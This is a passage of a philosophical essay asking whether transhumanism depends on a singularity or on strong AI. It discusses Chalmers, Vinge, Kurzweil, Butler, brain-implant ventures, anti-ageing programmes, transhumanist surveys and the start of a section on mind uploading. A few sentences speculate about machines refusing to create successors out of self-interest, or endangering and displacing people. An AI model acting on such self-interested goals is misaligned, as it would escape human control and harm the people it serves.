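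Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence is likely to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. His evidence for this is thin, as Thorstad objected. Chalmers's better reply is that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. A machine only 21 per cent more intelligent than its designers could still do a great deal if it worked a thousand times faster.

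Chalmers offers a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. It replaces intelligence with any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would then spread to other abilities only if they tended to improve along with it. He finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy. He also notes that the process could in principle start below the human level, with a machine that was poor at most things but good at improving itself.

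### How a singularity could fail to happen

The chain argument includes a premise that technology will continue to progress. Chalmers doesn't assume this. He says only what will happen "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The defeaters he mentions include active prevention, a simple lack of interest, and disasters such as nuclear war, any of which could stop progress in AI.

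If governments banned all work on machines more intelligent than people, and enforced the ban for a thousand years, there would be no singularity. Chalmers's conclusion would still be true, because he made an exception for defeaters such as this ban. The exception makes his argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. He could have counted anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, but he recognises that this would have made his conclusion almost trivial. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater. They would leave machines unable to create much better ones, so the premise that AI+ leads to AI++ would be false. The defeaters clause therefore covers only part of what "continuing progress" means, and the proportionality thesis has to cover the rest.

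Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is that people or machines won't want one. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI, since another country might then develop it first. Vinge says the same about governments in general. But Chalmers points out that the machines might stop a singularity, either because people had designed them not to create successors or because they saw that successors would not be in their interest.

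### Vinge's four routes

Chalmers concentrates on machines, but Vinge's 1993 paper lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence could arise:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
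- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Only Vinge's first route is plainly a strong AI route, and only because of the word "awake". Vinge concedes that there may never be a singularity if Searle or Penrose is right, because nobody could then automate the design of better hardware. Penrose's view could well rule out automated design, since he denies that computers can do everything human thinkers do. But Vinge concedes too much to Searle, who denies only that a computer would understand its designs. It is also strange that Vinge applies the concession to all four routes, even though the last three include people, who already have minds.

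A network that includes its users could be superhumanly intelligent even if no computer in it understood anything, because the users could do the understanding. In his 2005 talk, Vinge instead asks what would happen if the internet itself became alive and intelligent, which would be much closer to strong AI.

Vinge uses the term "intelligence amplification" for both networks and close links between people and computers. He thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and direct links to the brain. Even a link carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise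 had to communicate by choosing from menus. None of these projects needs a computer that matches people across all tasks, since people and computers can make up for each other's weaknesses.

He had hoped amplification would also be safer, but he was not sure it was. Amplified individuals might become "a rather sinister elite", and they would keep the competitive instincts humans evolved, which a machine built from scratch might lack.

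The biological route needs the least from computers. Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women". He thought a ceiling unlikely, and that if there was one, these geniuses might find a way through it. Chalmers counts drugs, surgery, genetics and even education among possible ways to enhance a brain, and agrees that enhanced people could start an intelligence explosion by finding still better enhancements.

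However, Chalmers suspects that biology would limit how fast and how intelligent such people could become. He expects enhancement to be at best the first stage, after which machines, or brains with no biological core left, would take over. If he is right, people could start a singularity without human-level AI but might need such AI to take it much further. His definitions also blur the line between people and machines, because he counts a person with a brain implant as artificial. A sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would therefore be an AI+, although nobody would doubt that this person had a mind.

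In 2002, More ranked a similar list of routes, which he took from Vinge. He accepted that a single AI might reach superintelligence on its own, but thought it more likely to come from networks of computers and users or from ever closer links between people and computers. He also expected biology to help in the early stages. AI systems' rapid gains in research since then favour the route he considered less likely. But people who direct AI agents also fit Vinge's description of amplification, so it may be hard to say which route the world is on.

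### What each meaning requires

More's AI-Singularity requires human-level AI by definition, and an intelligence explosion among machines probably requires it in practice. Accelerating change and a prediction horizon could come from many technologies. A surge could come from medicine, implants and networks, because More considers superintelligence central to a surge but doesn't say that a machine has to have it. Strong AI might be necessary only under a definition like Kornwachs's, in which machines surpass people even in love and self-consciousness.

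| Meaning of "singularity" | Does it need the strong AI thesis? | Does it need human-level AI? | Could it happen with neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction horizon | No | No | Yes |
| Accelerating change | No | No | Yes |
| More's surge | No | No | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion through enhanced people | No | Not to begin, but perhaps later | Yes, at least at first |
| Intelligence explosion among machines | No | Probably | Only if a less capable machine can improve itself |
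| More's AI-Singularity | No | Yes | No |
| Machines that surpass people in every human property (Kornwachs) | Perhaps | Yes | No |

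## From a singularity to transhumanism: the premises in between

Most of these meanings of "singularity" leave open what happens to people. More's surge is an exception, because it is a passage of people to a posthuman condition, and anyone who expects one already expects something close to what transhumanists hope for. An intelligence explosion among machines, however, could end in a world without people. To get from such an explosion to transhumanism, the chain argument needs three more premises:

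1. People take part in the change.
2. Those who come out of it are still us, or our continuation.
3. The result is desirable.

This step, like the chain as a whole, can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. If each of the three premises has a 0.8 chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 0.51.

### Where an explosion would leave people

Chalmers sees four options for people in a world with machines more intelligent than any human: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, they share a world, but people are the machines' inferiors. Under integration, people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains directly or by copying them into computers and enhancing the copies.

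Chalmers prefers integration to isolation or inferiority. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority might be unworkable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it could make human lives much less significant. He allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be their peer.

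| Scenario | Chalmers's option | Do people take part? | Is the outcome still us? | Does the human condition improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people (Moravec) | Extinction | No | Only if machines can be our descendants | No |
| Machines leave people behind | Isolation or inferiority | No, though they may benefit | Yes | Perhaps |
| Machines raise people to their level | Integration | Yes, if the machines choose to help | Disputed | Probably, if it is still us |
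| People merge with machines (Kurzweil) | Integration | Yes, if the technology arrives in time | Disputed | Probably, if it is still us |

The participation premise requires that the machines bring people along, but nothing in the argument for an explosion implies that they would. Chalmers points out that the machines could endanger people without being hostile. If a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. If it valued people only as one kind of conscious being among others, their chances would still be unclear, because it might calculate that a city's electricity could support far more minds of its own kind.

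One possible reply is that very intelligent machines would also be morally good. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". Chalmers takes this seriously but leans towards David Hume's view that a system can have any values, however intelligent it is.

Kornwachs argues that the promises people make for AI and robotics can hold only until machines start to define their own purposes. He calls any promise beyond that point obviously irrational. His judgment goes too far, since machines that set their own purposes might include human welfare. But anyone who makes such a promise has to explain why the machines would include it.

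People could also benefit from superintelligent machines without becoming cleverer or understanding how the machines helped them. If the machines cured every disease and stopped ageing, the human condition would improve fundamentally. This would satisfy More's basic definition of transhumanism, though it would disappoint transhumanists who want superintelligence for themselves.

The benefits might also reach only some people. In More and Kurzweil's 2002 exchange, More worried about those "left behind, temporarily or permanently" because their culture or government had blocked a technology. If a thousand people became posthuman while eight billion stayed as they were, we could hardly say that the human condition had improved.

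### Slavery and extinction

Kornwachs says that the singularity version may include his last two steps, conflict with possible slavery and then extinction. Neither step fits a definition that requires the human condition to improve, because slavery makes it worse for the enslaved and extinction leaves no human condition to improve. A committed opponent of transhumanism could also predict a singularity with these steps.

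The other half of More's definition is about continuing the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Machines that drove people to extinction could count as intelligent life. But the definition, as Hofkirchner and Kreowski quote it in their preface, also requires "life-promoting principles and values" to guide the process, and a war of extermination would hardly meet that requirement. Someone who would welcome the machines' victory anyway is closer to what Krüger calls technological posthumanism.

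A species can also disappear without conflict or killing. Suppose that over two centuries everyone chooses to become posthuman and nobody has unmodified children. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct. This would complete Kornwachs's step B, the merging of people and robots. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that merging with AI is probably the best people can hope for. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even this "good case" would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. Whether that would be a loss depends on the continuity premise, because if people survived the merging, the species would end without its last members dying from the change.

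### Descendants and survivors

Kurzweil dislikes the word "posthuman". He told More he would rather call the time after the singularity "post biological", because its inhabitants could still count as human. Their intelligence would derive from human designs and from studying how the human brain works, and it would carry on "our (better) human values", or at least he thinks people should strive for that.

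Derivation is a weak kind of continuity. If machines inherited human science and music after the last person had died, human culture would have continued in some sense, but nobody's life would have become longer or better.

Defenders of replacement sometimes compare the machines to children. Parents can be glad that their children will outlive and surpass them. But parents usually hope that their own lives will go well too, and they do not expect their children to put an end to them. Chalmers says that self-interest favours enhancing or emulating people over building unrelated machines, while morality might favour either that or creating "an objectively better species". Someone who cares only about how much intelligence or happiness the universe contains could therefore welcome the new species. That position is coherent, but it is no longer about improving the human condition.

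### Butler's two letters

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* offers a good test of the value premise from long before anyone spoke of transhumanism. The English writer sent it in 1863 as a letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He applied the theory of evolution to machinery, tracing its development from the lever to the steamship and from bulky medieval clocks to the watch. He argued that people were building their own successor as ruler of the earth. They were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race".

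Butler expected this to take ages, and he thought machines would long depend on people to build and repair them. So he predicted machines that surpass people, but no intelligence explosion. He also thought people would probably be better off under the machines than in their "present wild state". The machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because the machines needed them.

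Butler nevertheless concluded that people should destroy every machine at once, and that if they found this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun.

The letter is playful, and Butler probably didn't want his readers to destroy their machines. But his position is consistent, which is enough to show that the value premise needs its own defence. He accepts that machines will surpass people and make them more comfortable, but still rejects the outcome, because people would have no more control over their future than a well-fed horse has over where it is driven. Anyone who calls a future desirable because people in it are healthy and content has to answer this objection.

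A transhumanist could reply that Butler's objection applies to humans becoming inferior to machines, not to humans integrating with them. Butler made much the same reply himself two years later in *Lucubratio Ebria*, an article for the same newspaper, where he argued that machines are extra limbs rather than rivals. In his view, the first ape to carry a stick had added to its own body, and people had been doing the same ever since with umbrellas, spectacles and false teeth. He also described a railway train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once.

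Machines overtake people in Butler's first letter, but people advance by means of machines in the second, so his verdict changes along with the participation premise. He also noticed that participation would depend on wealth. A rich man could attach a steamship to himself and travel to England whenever he liked, while a poor man could go only as far as his legs would carry him. Butler suggested, half seriously, that the main varieties of the human race were now the rich and the poor. He added that a man who commands the power of a thousand horses is more highly organised than a man who commands one, but not necessarily better. So even when people take part, their greater ability doesn't guarantee that the value premise is true.

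### Kurzweil's order of events

In his 2002 exchange with More, Kurzweil used "transhumanist" to describe a stage of history rather than a view about what is desirable. He expected strong AI, by which he meant human-level AI, to come first. A relatively brief "transhumanist period" would follow, in which people and machines grow closer together. It would give way to a "posthumanist period", in which nonbiological intelligence vastly exceeds that of unenhanced people.

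This order doesn't match the chain argument, in which the singularity comes before transhumanism. Kurzweil expected that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges couldn't tell it from a person. He put the singularity at around 2045 because he thought the other technologies would need time to mature. He didn't date the two periods, but if the posthumanist one begins around the singularity, the transhumanist period is the roughly 16 years leading up to it.

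Kurzweil's 2024 book is titled *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*. According to the publisher's summary, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. The summary also gives 2045 as the date by which people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and make themselves a million times more intelligent, which it calls the singularity. In a passage that Publishers Weekly quotes, Kurzweil says that superhuman AI will help people build this connection, which will extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with "virtual neurons" in the cloud. *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024), a review on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), explains that this merging belongs to the fifth of Kurzweil's six epochs in the history of the universe. The first four brought chemistry, life, brains, and humans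 able to act on their thoughts with their hands.

The dates have hardly changed since 2002, but merging with machines was then a short phase on the way to something else and is now central. The definition now includes the participation premise, so there is no singularity in this sense unless someone merges with a machine, however intelligent the machines become. The step from a singularity to transhumanism is then easier to defend, but showing that a singularity is coming is harder, because progress in AI is no longer enough.

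The new timetable also leaves people in Chalmers's position of inferiority for 5 to 15 years if machines become superintelligent in the 2030s and people can't connect to them until 2045. Whether people could ever merge with the machines would then depend on the machines' goals, or on their owners' goals if the owners were still in control.

### Merging to keep up

Some people building AI or brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it, reverse the chain argument and say that people must enhance themselves because superhuman AI is coming. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", arguing that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He used "merge" to cover both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. He wrote that the alternative was for people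 to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, words that The Nation (2026) quotes critically.

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has given the same reason. He told Axios that merging with machines was necessary to overcome the "existential threat" of AI (*Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*). *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) reports that Neuralink's long-term goal is a closer symbiosis between people and AI, which Musk hopes to achieve by letting people communicate much faster. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Musk planned to make more implants this year so that people could keep pace with superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on such systems, wants to put off having children until implants can augment their intelligence.

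Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* that a device to help people use and understand very capable AI was "equally important as AGI itself". OpenAI, one of the investors, is more restrained. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), it describes brain–computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI and expects AI to speed up the research.

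The technology is far from what the argument requires. Neuralink's implants let paralysed people control computers and robot arms, but the electrodes in such devices pick up only nearby neurons and reach a few millimetres into the brain. Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound, which reaches several centimetres, and proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect. The company hasn't said how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumes this would take gene therapy, and notes that no current therapy could spread widely enough and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Blania expects the work to take many years, and Merge Labs will begin with medical trials.

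Even if the technology worked, the argument would be a strange basis for transhumanism. Someone could accept Altman's reasoning, get an implant, and still wish that nobody had ever built superhuman AI. That person would regard merging as the least bad option, whereas transhumanists think enhancement is worth having even without that AI. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap* comes close to this defensive view. It argues that limiting the technology would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world unless they fuse with machines faster.

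Competition could also push people into merging. D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that a colleague will get a chip first, and that others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in (reproduced in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. People would then take part, but their participation would be poor evidence that they thought the result desirable. If everyone got an implant only because everyone else had one, most might have preferred a world in which nobody had one.

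An implant also probably would not let anyone keep up for long. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. An interface moves information in and out of the brain faster, but the neurons still work at their old speed. If just 1 per cent of a merged person's thinking depends on them, the whole process can never become more than 100 times faster, a limit that doesn't apply to a machine with no brain attached. Merging might not end the conflict that Altman fears either, because the connection could give an AI with its own goals access to someone's brain.

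Giving up the biological core raises the question of whether the person would survive. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. After 100 months nothing biological is left, but it is hard to name a month in which he died. Chalmers is reasonably confident that he would survive, though an opponent could say that he faded away by degrees. (Copying a whole brain at once is harder to defend, since the original might still be alive next to the copy.)

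His example doesn't quite fit merging, because the new circuits do only what the old neurons did, while people who want to merge with AI want parts that do much more. If AI made someone's mind a million times more powerful, the original brain would contribute about a millionth of that power. Kurzweil could answer that growing up also transforms a mind. A forty-year-old shares few memories or opinions with the four-year-old she once was, and nobody thinks the child has died. But she grew up with one brain, and its past shaped everything she became. A merged mind would get most of its abilities from a system that had never been part of the original person.

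Some theories tie a person's survival to the living brain or body, and on these she would survive an implant but not the loss of her brain. Others tie it to memory and character, so she might survive both if enough of her memory and character still shaped what the merged mind thought and wanted. The implants least likely to threaten her survival are therefore also the least likely to let her keep up with the machines. If she gave up her brain to keep up, she could not be sure that she would survive.

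## Improving and extending human life without strong AI

Someone who only wants a longer and healthier life doesn't need to keep up with machines, and so never has to decide whether to give up their brain to do it. The wish is also far older than computers. More quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker who suggested in 1795 that people might one day die only from unusual accidents or a slow decline, and that human life might then have "no assignable limit". Extropian transhumanists pursue the same aim with drugs, genetics and implants.

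### The extropian principles

More published the first version of his Principles of Extropy in 1990. The 2003 version has seven principles:

- Perpetual progress: seek more intelligence, more wisdom and an open-ended lifespan, and keep removing political, cultural, biological and psychological limits.
- Self-transformation: keep improving oneself ethically, intellectually and physically, through learning and experiment as well as technology.
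- Practical optimism: believe that radical improvement is possible, and work for it instead of waiting for it.
- Intelligent technology: design technology as a means to better lives and not as an end in itself.
- Open society: favour free communication, experiment, the rule of law and decentralised power.
- Self-direction: think independently, take responsibility for one's own life and respect others.
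- Rational thinking: prefer reason to blind faith, and keep questioning one's beliefs.

None of these requires a singularity, because they concern what people should value and how they should act. The fourth is about using technology intelligently, which doesn't have to involve AI and could mean using a good hearing aid.

Critics such as Ihde have accused transhumanists of longing for paradise. More answers that a paradise is static, and he coined the word "extropia" for a goal that keeps receding as society approaches it. The difference matters for the chain argument because a perfect final state would need something to bring it about, and a singularity would be an obvious candidate. If transhumanists instead want continual improvement, each step is worth having by itself. A drug that gave people ten more healthy years would be a success even if no other drug followed it.

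More also leaves methods and dates open, so two people can both want to abolish ageing but disagree about how to do it and how long it will take. In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More complained that some advocates of long life apparently didn't exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He had been trying to lengthen his own life since his early teens.

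If More was right to expect very long life before superintelligence, long life can't depend on superintelligence, though it could still depend on less capable AI. His vision as a whole may still depend on superintelligence, which he called "a central aspect and driver" of the surge. Achieving everything he includes in the posthuman condition requires much greater intelligence from some source, though living to 150 may not.

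The movement's shared documents are similar. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 calls for concern for all sentient beings, including any artificial ones, but doesn't mention a singularity. The movement's FAQ defines transhumanism by its aim of eliminating ageing and greatly enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the version edited by Bostrom (2003), covers superintelligence, uploading and the singularity in separate entries.

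Bostrom includes machine intelligence in his attempt to derive the core transhumanist values. The core value on his list, which James Hughes (2007) reproduces in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, is having the opportunity to explore transhuman and posthuman ways of being. Bostrom puts developing machine intelligence under "getting smarter", alongside making individuals and groups smarter, so he treats it as one route among several.

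### What the programmes require

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey has proposed the best-known programme against ageing. He treats ageing as damage that builds up in the body. Some cells die and are not replaced, others stop working but do not die, mutations accumulate, and waste collects inside cells and between them. A drug that slowed this process would do little for people who were already old, so de Grey wants to repair the damage at intervals. Stem cells might replace lost cells, for example, and drugs might remove those that have stopped working. But doctors would need a safe treatment for every important kind of damage, since a person with restored arteries can still die of cancer.

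Genetic selection starts with in vitro fertilisation, which produces several embryos. A laboratory tests their DNA, and the parents choose one. This works well for avoiding diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence is much harder to select for, because thousands of genetic differences each have a tiny effect on it. If a test could account for 10 per cent of the variation in IQ, picking the best-scoring of five embryos would, on standard assumptions, gain about 4 IQ points over picking one at random. With ten embryos, the gain would be about 5. A much larger gain would require far more embryos or a far better test, and a better test would require genetic data from many more people.

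Gene editing changes DNA instead of choosing among existing versions. In CRISPR, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a particular stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. Researchers have to get these tools into the right cells and avoid cutting in the wrong places. They may have to reach billions of cells in an adult but only one or a few in an embryo. However, a mistake in an embryo could affect every cell in the body and pass to later generations.

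Gene therapy can also add a gene without editing any existing one. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson travelled to the Honduran island of Roatán for an experimental therapy of this sort, which makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. One man's experience can't show whether the therapy lengthens life, which would take a trial with many patients and a comparison group, probably lasting many years.

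Drugs and implants can improve human abilities without strong AI. Athletes at the Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in 2026, could use performance-enhancing drugs that ordinary competitions ban. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical signals that stimulate the hearing nerve, and they have let many deaf people understand speech. Their designers had to learn how the nerve encodes sound, but they didn't need a machine that could understand speech.

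### Sorgner's carbon-based transhumanism

The German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner bases his version of transhumanism on biological life. In *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, a reply to critics, he argues that human evolution is more likely to continue in carbon-based bodies than in silicon. The sociologist Steve Fuller had called this approach "bioconservative" because it turns away from the digital future that Fuller associates with the transhumanists of the 1990s. Sorgner answers that he doesn't rule out silicon-based persons but thinks they are unlikely to appear soon. He adds that nobody can say scientifically what the world will be like in a hundred years.

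He also rejects any single standard of a better human being. Settlers on another planet might benefit from smaller bodies that need less food and water, and in some cultures deafness might be an advantage. He would count either change as an enhancement for people whose lives it improved. His version depends even less on a singularity than More's, because an enhancement doesn't have to make anyone stronger, cleverer or longer-lived.

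In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, his chapter in the collection *Philosophies of Transhumanism*, Sorgner (2026) prefers to speak of a longer "healthspan", the part of life a person spends in good health. He considers it disingenuous to promise immortality. He cites research in which as many as 80 per cent of respondents wanted to live past 120 if they would still be healthy.

Sorgner does not expect strong AI in the near future. By strong AI he means a machine with all human capabilities, which he suggests include consciousness, self-awareness and emotion. He points out that nobody has yet produced even digital life. Computer viruses don't qualify, because they have no metabolism. He would see something like intention in a self-driving car only if it decided to drive to the North Sea to enjoy the fresh air.

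These are reasons to doubt that conscious machines are close, but they only weakly suggest that machines can't match people at research, which may not require a metabolism or the ability to enjoy physical sensations. They also don't support his conclusion that AI is not an existential risk, since a machine could be dangerous without being alive. But he can consistently doubt that machines will soon have minds and still want technology to give people longer, healthier lives.

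Sorgner does rely heavily on ordinary AI. He expects exciting breakthroughs from combining AI with biotechnology, and says that AI needs large amounts of data to succeed. He therefore wants a European public institution to collect people's personal data, have algorithms process nearly all of it, and spend the profits on universal health insurance. He admits that an authoritarian government could abuse such a system. The plan would suffer badly if all progress in AI stopped, but not if only strong AI were delayed.

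### How many transhumanists expect a singularity

Natasha Vita-More, who wrote a *Transhuman Manifesto* in 1983, also has a chapter in the collection. In *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World*, Vita-More (2026) states that belief in a singularity does not define transhumanism and is not required to take part in it. She says that many transhumanists expect to extend healthy biological life in the near and medium term, and that uploading is only one speculative possibility. She and Sorgner disagree about whether other transhumanists hold perfection as an ideal. She says it is largely foreign to transhumanism, while he finds a clear ideal of perfection in the "classic" version that he associates with Bostrom.

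Vita-More is defending her own movement against what she considers distortions, so it helps to look at surveys of transhumanists. Hughes, a sociologist, surveyed members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2004 and 2005. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), by a critic of the movement, reported on the association's next survey. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) gives the results of an online poll that the Terasem Movement funded. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom and Hughes founded, has also polled its readers. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* discusses one of these polls, and *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) discusses another.

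| Survey | Who answered | Findings on a singularity or sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2004–2005 | More than 1,100 members | No statement about a singularity among the ten that members agreed on most |
| World Transhumanist Association, 2007 | Members | Almost a third expected new technology to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040" |
| IEET, 2009 | Readers | 6 per cent of choices went to a singularity being "certain" before mid-century |
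| Terasem, 2012 | 818 self-described transhumanists | 56.5 per cent predicted accelerating progress and then a singularity |
| IEET, 2013 | More than 400 readers | Almost half supported transhumanism and singularitarianism, a quarter only transhumanism, and a third neither |

The results vary so much partly because the questions differed. The 2007 question doesn't mention AI or a singularity, and someone could have agreed with it because they feared an engineered plague. The 2009 question was about certainty, which is a demanding standard. The polling software also reported each statement's share of all the choices people made. If 100 readers each chose five statements, and 30 of them chose the one about a singularity, it would receive 30 of 500 choices, or 6 per cent, although 30 per cent of the readers agreed with it.

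Terasem's figure is the highest, but Pellissier found many respondents among the social media followers of well-known futurists. One editor, Amara Angelica, declined to link to the poll because she was concerned about its methods and about privacy. Respondents also had to pick one prediction from a short list, and about a quarter chose slow progress instead.

About a third of the transhumanists in a 2013 poll were hostile or indifferent to "singularitarianism", and even support for it is hard to interpret. Only 52 per cent of its supporters expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, and so did 31 per cent of the other respondents. Hughes concluded that it wasn't clear what the supporters had in mind.

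These surveys all relied on volunteers, so they can't show what share of transhumanists worldwide expect a singularity. But many respondents who call themselves transhumanists don't expect one, so not every transhumanist takes it for granted.

The surveys found much more agreement about enhancement. In 2005, 92 per cent of the association's members thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80 per cent thought the same about living for hundreds of years. Terasem's respondents named brain enhancement (85 per cent), health (85 per cent) and radical life extension (80 per cent) as their top ambitions. *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes, 2017) lists fourteen statements that identify "technoprogressives", left-leaning supporters of enhancement. The statements include long life and higher intelligence but not a singularity. A former editor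 of *h+*, a transhumanist magazine, recalls in Mindplex that between 2007 and 2010 people in the movement talked mostly about life extension and other enhancements.

Most transhumanists, however, hold views about the mind that are close to strong AI. Hughes reports that nearly all of them think self-aware machines are possible. In 2005, 78 per cent would have considered uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person. Pellissier (2012) reports that Terasem's respondents ranked an uploaded mind in a cyborg body as the most appealing way to extend life. If strong AI is false, most transhumanists are probably wrong about something they care about, but they would still have the same reasons to want treatments for ageing.

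### Three ways of needing AI

The claim that this programme needs AI might mean that nobody could ever complete it without AI, that nobody could complete it by a certain date without AI, or that it requires a machine that understands what it is doing.

Modest improvements to human life don't require strong AI. Researchers developed vaccines, in vitro fertilisation and the cochlear implant without any machine that could do research. But those successes don't show that people could cure ageing without AI. The processes that cause ageing might interact in so many ways that human researchers would never understand them. In that case AI would be necessary in practice, even though it isn't part of the goal of living longer. Nobody knows whether ageing is that complicated. Confidence that people could reach a goal without AI should fall as the goal becomes more radical.

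The second claim is often true, and it matters most to people alive now. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150.

Suppose a woman of 60 can expect to live another 25 years, and human researchers would need 80 years to develop a treatment that reverses ageing. Without AI, the treatment comes 55 years too late for her. If AI makes all the work ten times faster, it arrives in eight years, when she is 68. But suppose 20 of the 80 years are clinical trials that AI can't shorten, because doctors have to wait to see how patients fare. The other 60 years of work shrink to six, and the treatment arrives after 26 years, a year too late. She would need both AI and shorter trials to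 benefit, though her great-grandchildren might get the treatment without either.

Amodei's forecast depends on what AI can do in biology. Many drugs work by binding to a particular molecule in the body. AI models can already design new proteins, and some have bound to their intended targets in laboratory tests. Binding is an early step, since a protein can bind to its target and still be useless or harmful as a medicine.

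This does not support the third claim, that the programme needs strong AI. A protein binds to its target because of its shape and chemistry, whether or not its designer understood anything. Even Amodei's tenfold acceleration would require only human-level AI or something close to it.

### Does perpetual progress assume that progress will continue?

More's first principle is about what to seek, so it differs from the chain argument's similar-sounding premise that technology will keep progressing. People can seek something without believing that they will get it, and More says explicitly that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable.

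The extropian version does need some further progress, because present medicine can't give anyone 150 healthy years. More accepts this, and Bostrom lists technological progress as one of three basic conditions for realising transhumanist values, along with global security and wide access. But this takes much less progress than a singularity would. The progress could be slow, and it could stop for good after a few major discoveries.

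Improvement also doesn't have to be limitless. In IEET's 2013 survey, a quarter of technoprogressives did not agree that human progress is limitless "through science and reason". Verdoux, writing as Torres (2009), combines "theoretical pessimism" about humanity's survival with "practical optimism" about working to improve its chances in *Rational Capitulationism*.

An open-ended lifespan requires more progress than the other extropian aims do. De Grey thinks the first treatments only have to keep people alive until better ones arrive. He uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. If medicine adds half a year for every year that passes, the same woman of 60 with 25 years left will live to 110. If it adds a full year, she will still have 25 years left for as long as progress keeps up that pace.

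If progress stopped when she was 90, she could expect to die at about 115. She would not have the open-ended life that More advocates in his first principle, but she would live 30 years longer than she had expected at 60.

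## Mind uploading and collective minds: two disputed cases

Many people in the extropian tradition want more than a few extra decades of life. They hope to leave the body behind through mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer by simulating the brain in enough detail. Häggström calls this the ultimate dream of many transhumanists. An upload could travel as a computer file and move from one robot body to another. It could also keep backup copies, so a fatal accident would erase only the memories formed since the last backup.

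Kornwachs places uploading in the extropian version of transhumanism, which he says does not need strong AI. He is right that gene therapy and hearing implants don't need it. But an upload is a program running on a computer, and if no program can have a mind, uploading would not give anyone a longer life.

### Scanning, translation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that Häggström still recommends as the main guide to the technology, distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outward results, while an emulation produces them through the same internal steps as the original. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would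 probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

Uploading has three stages:

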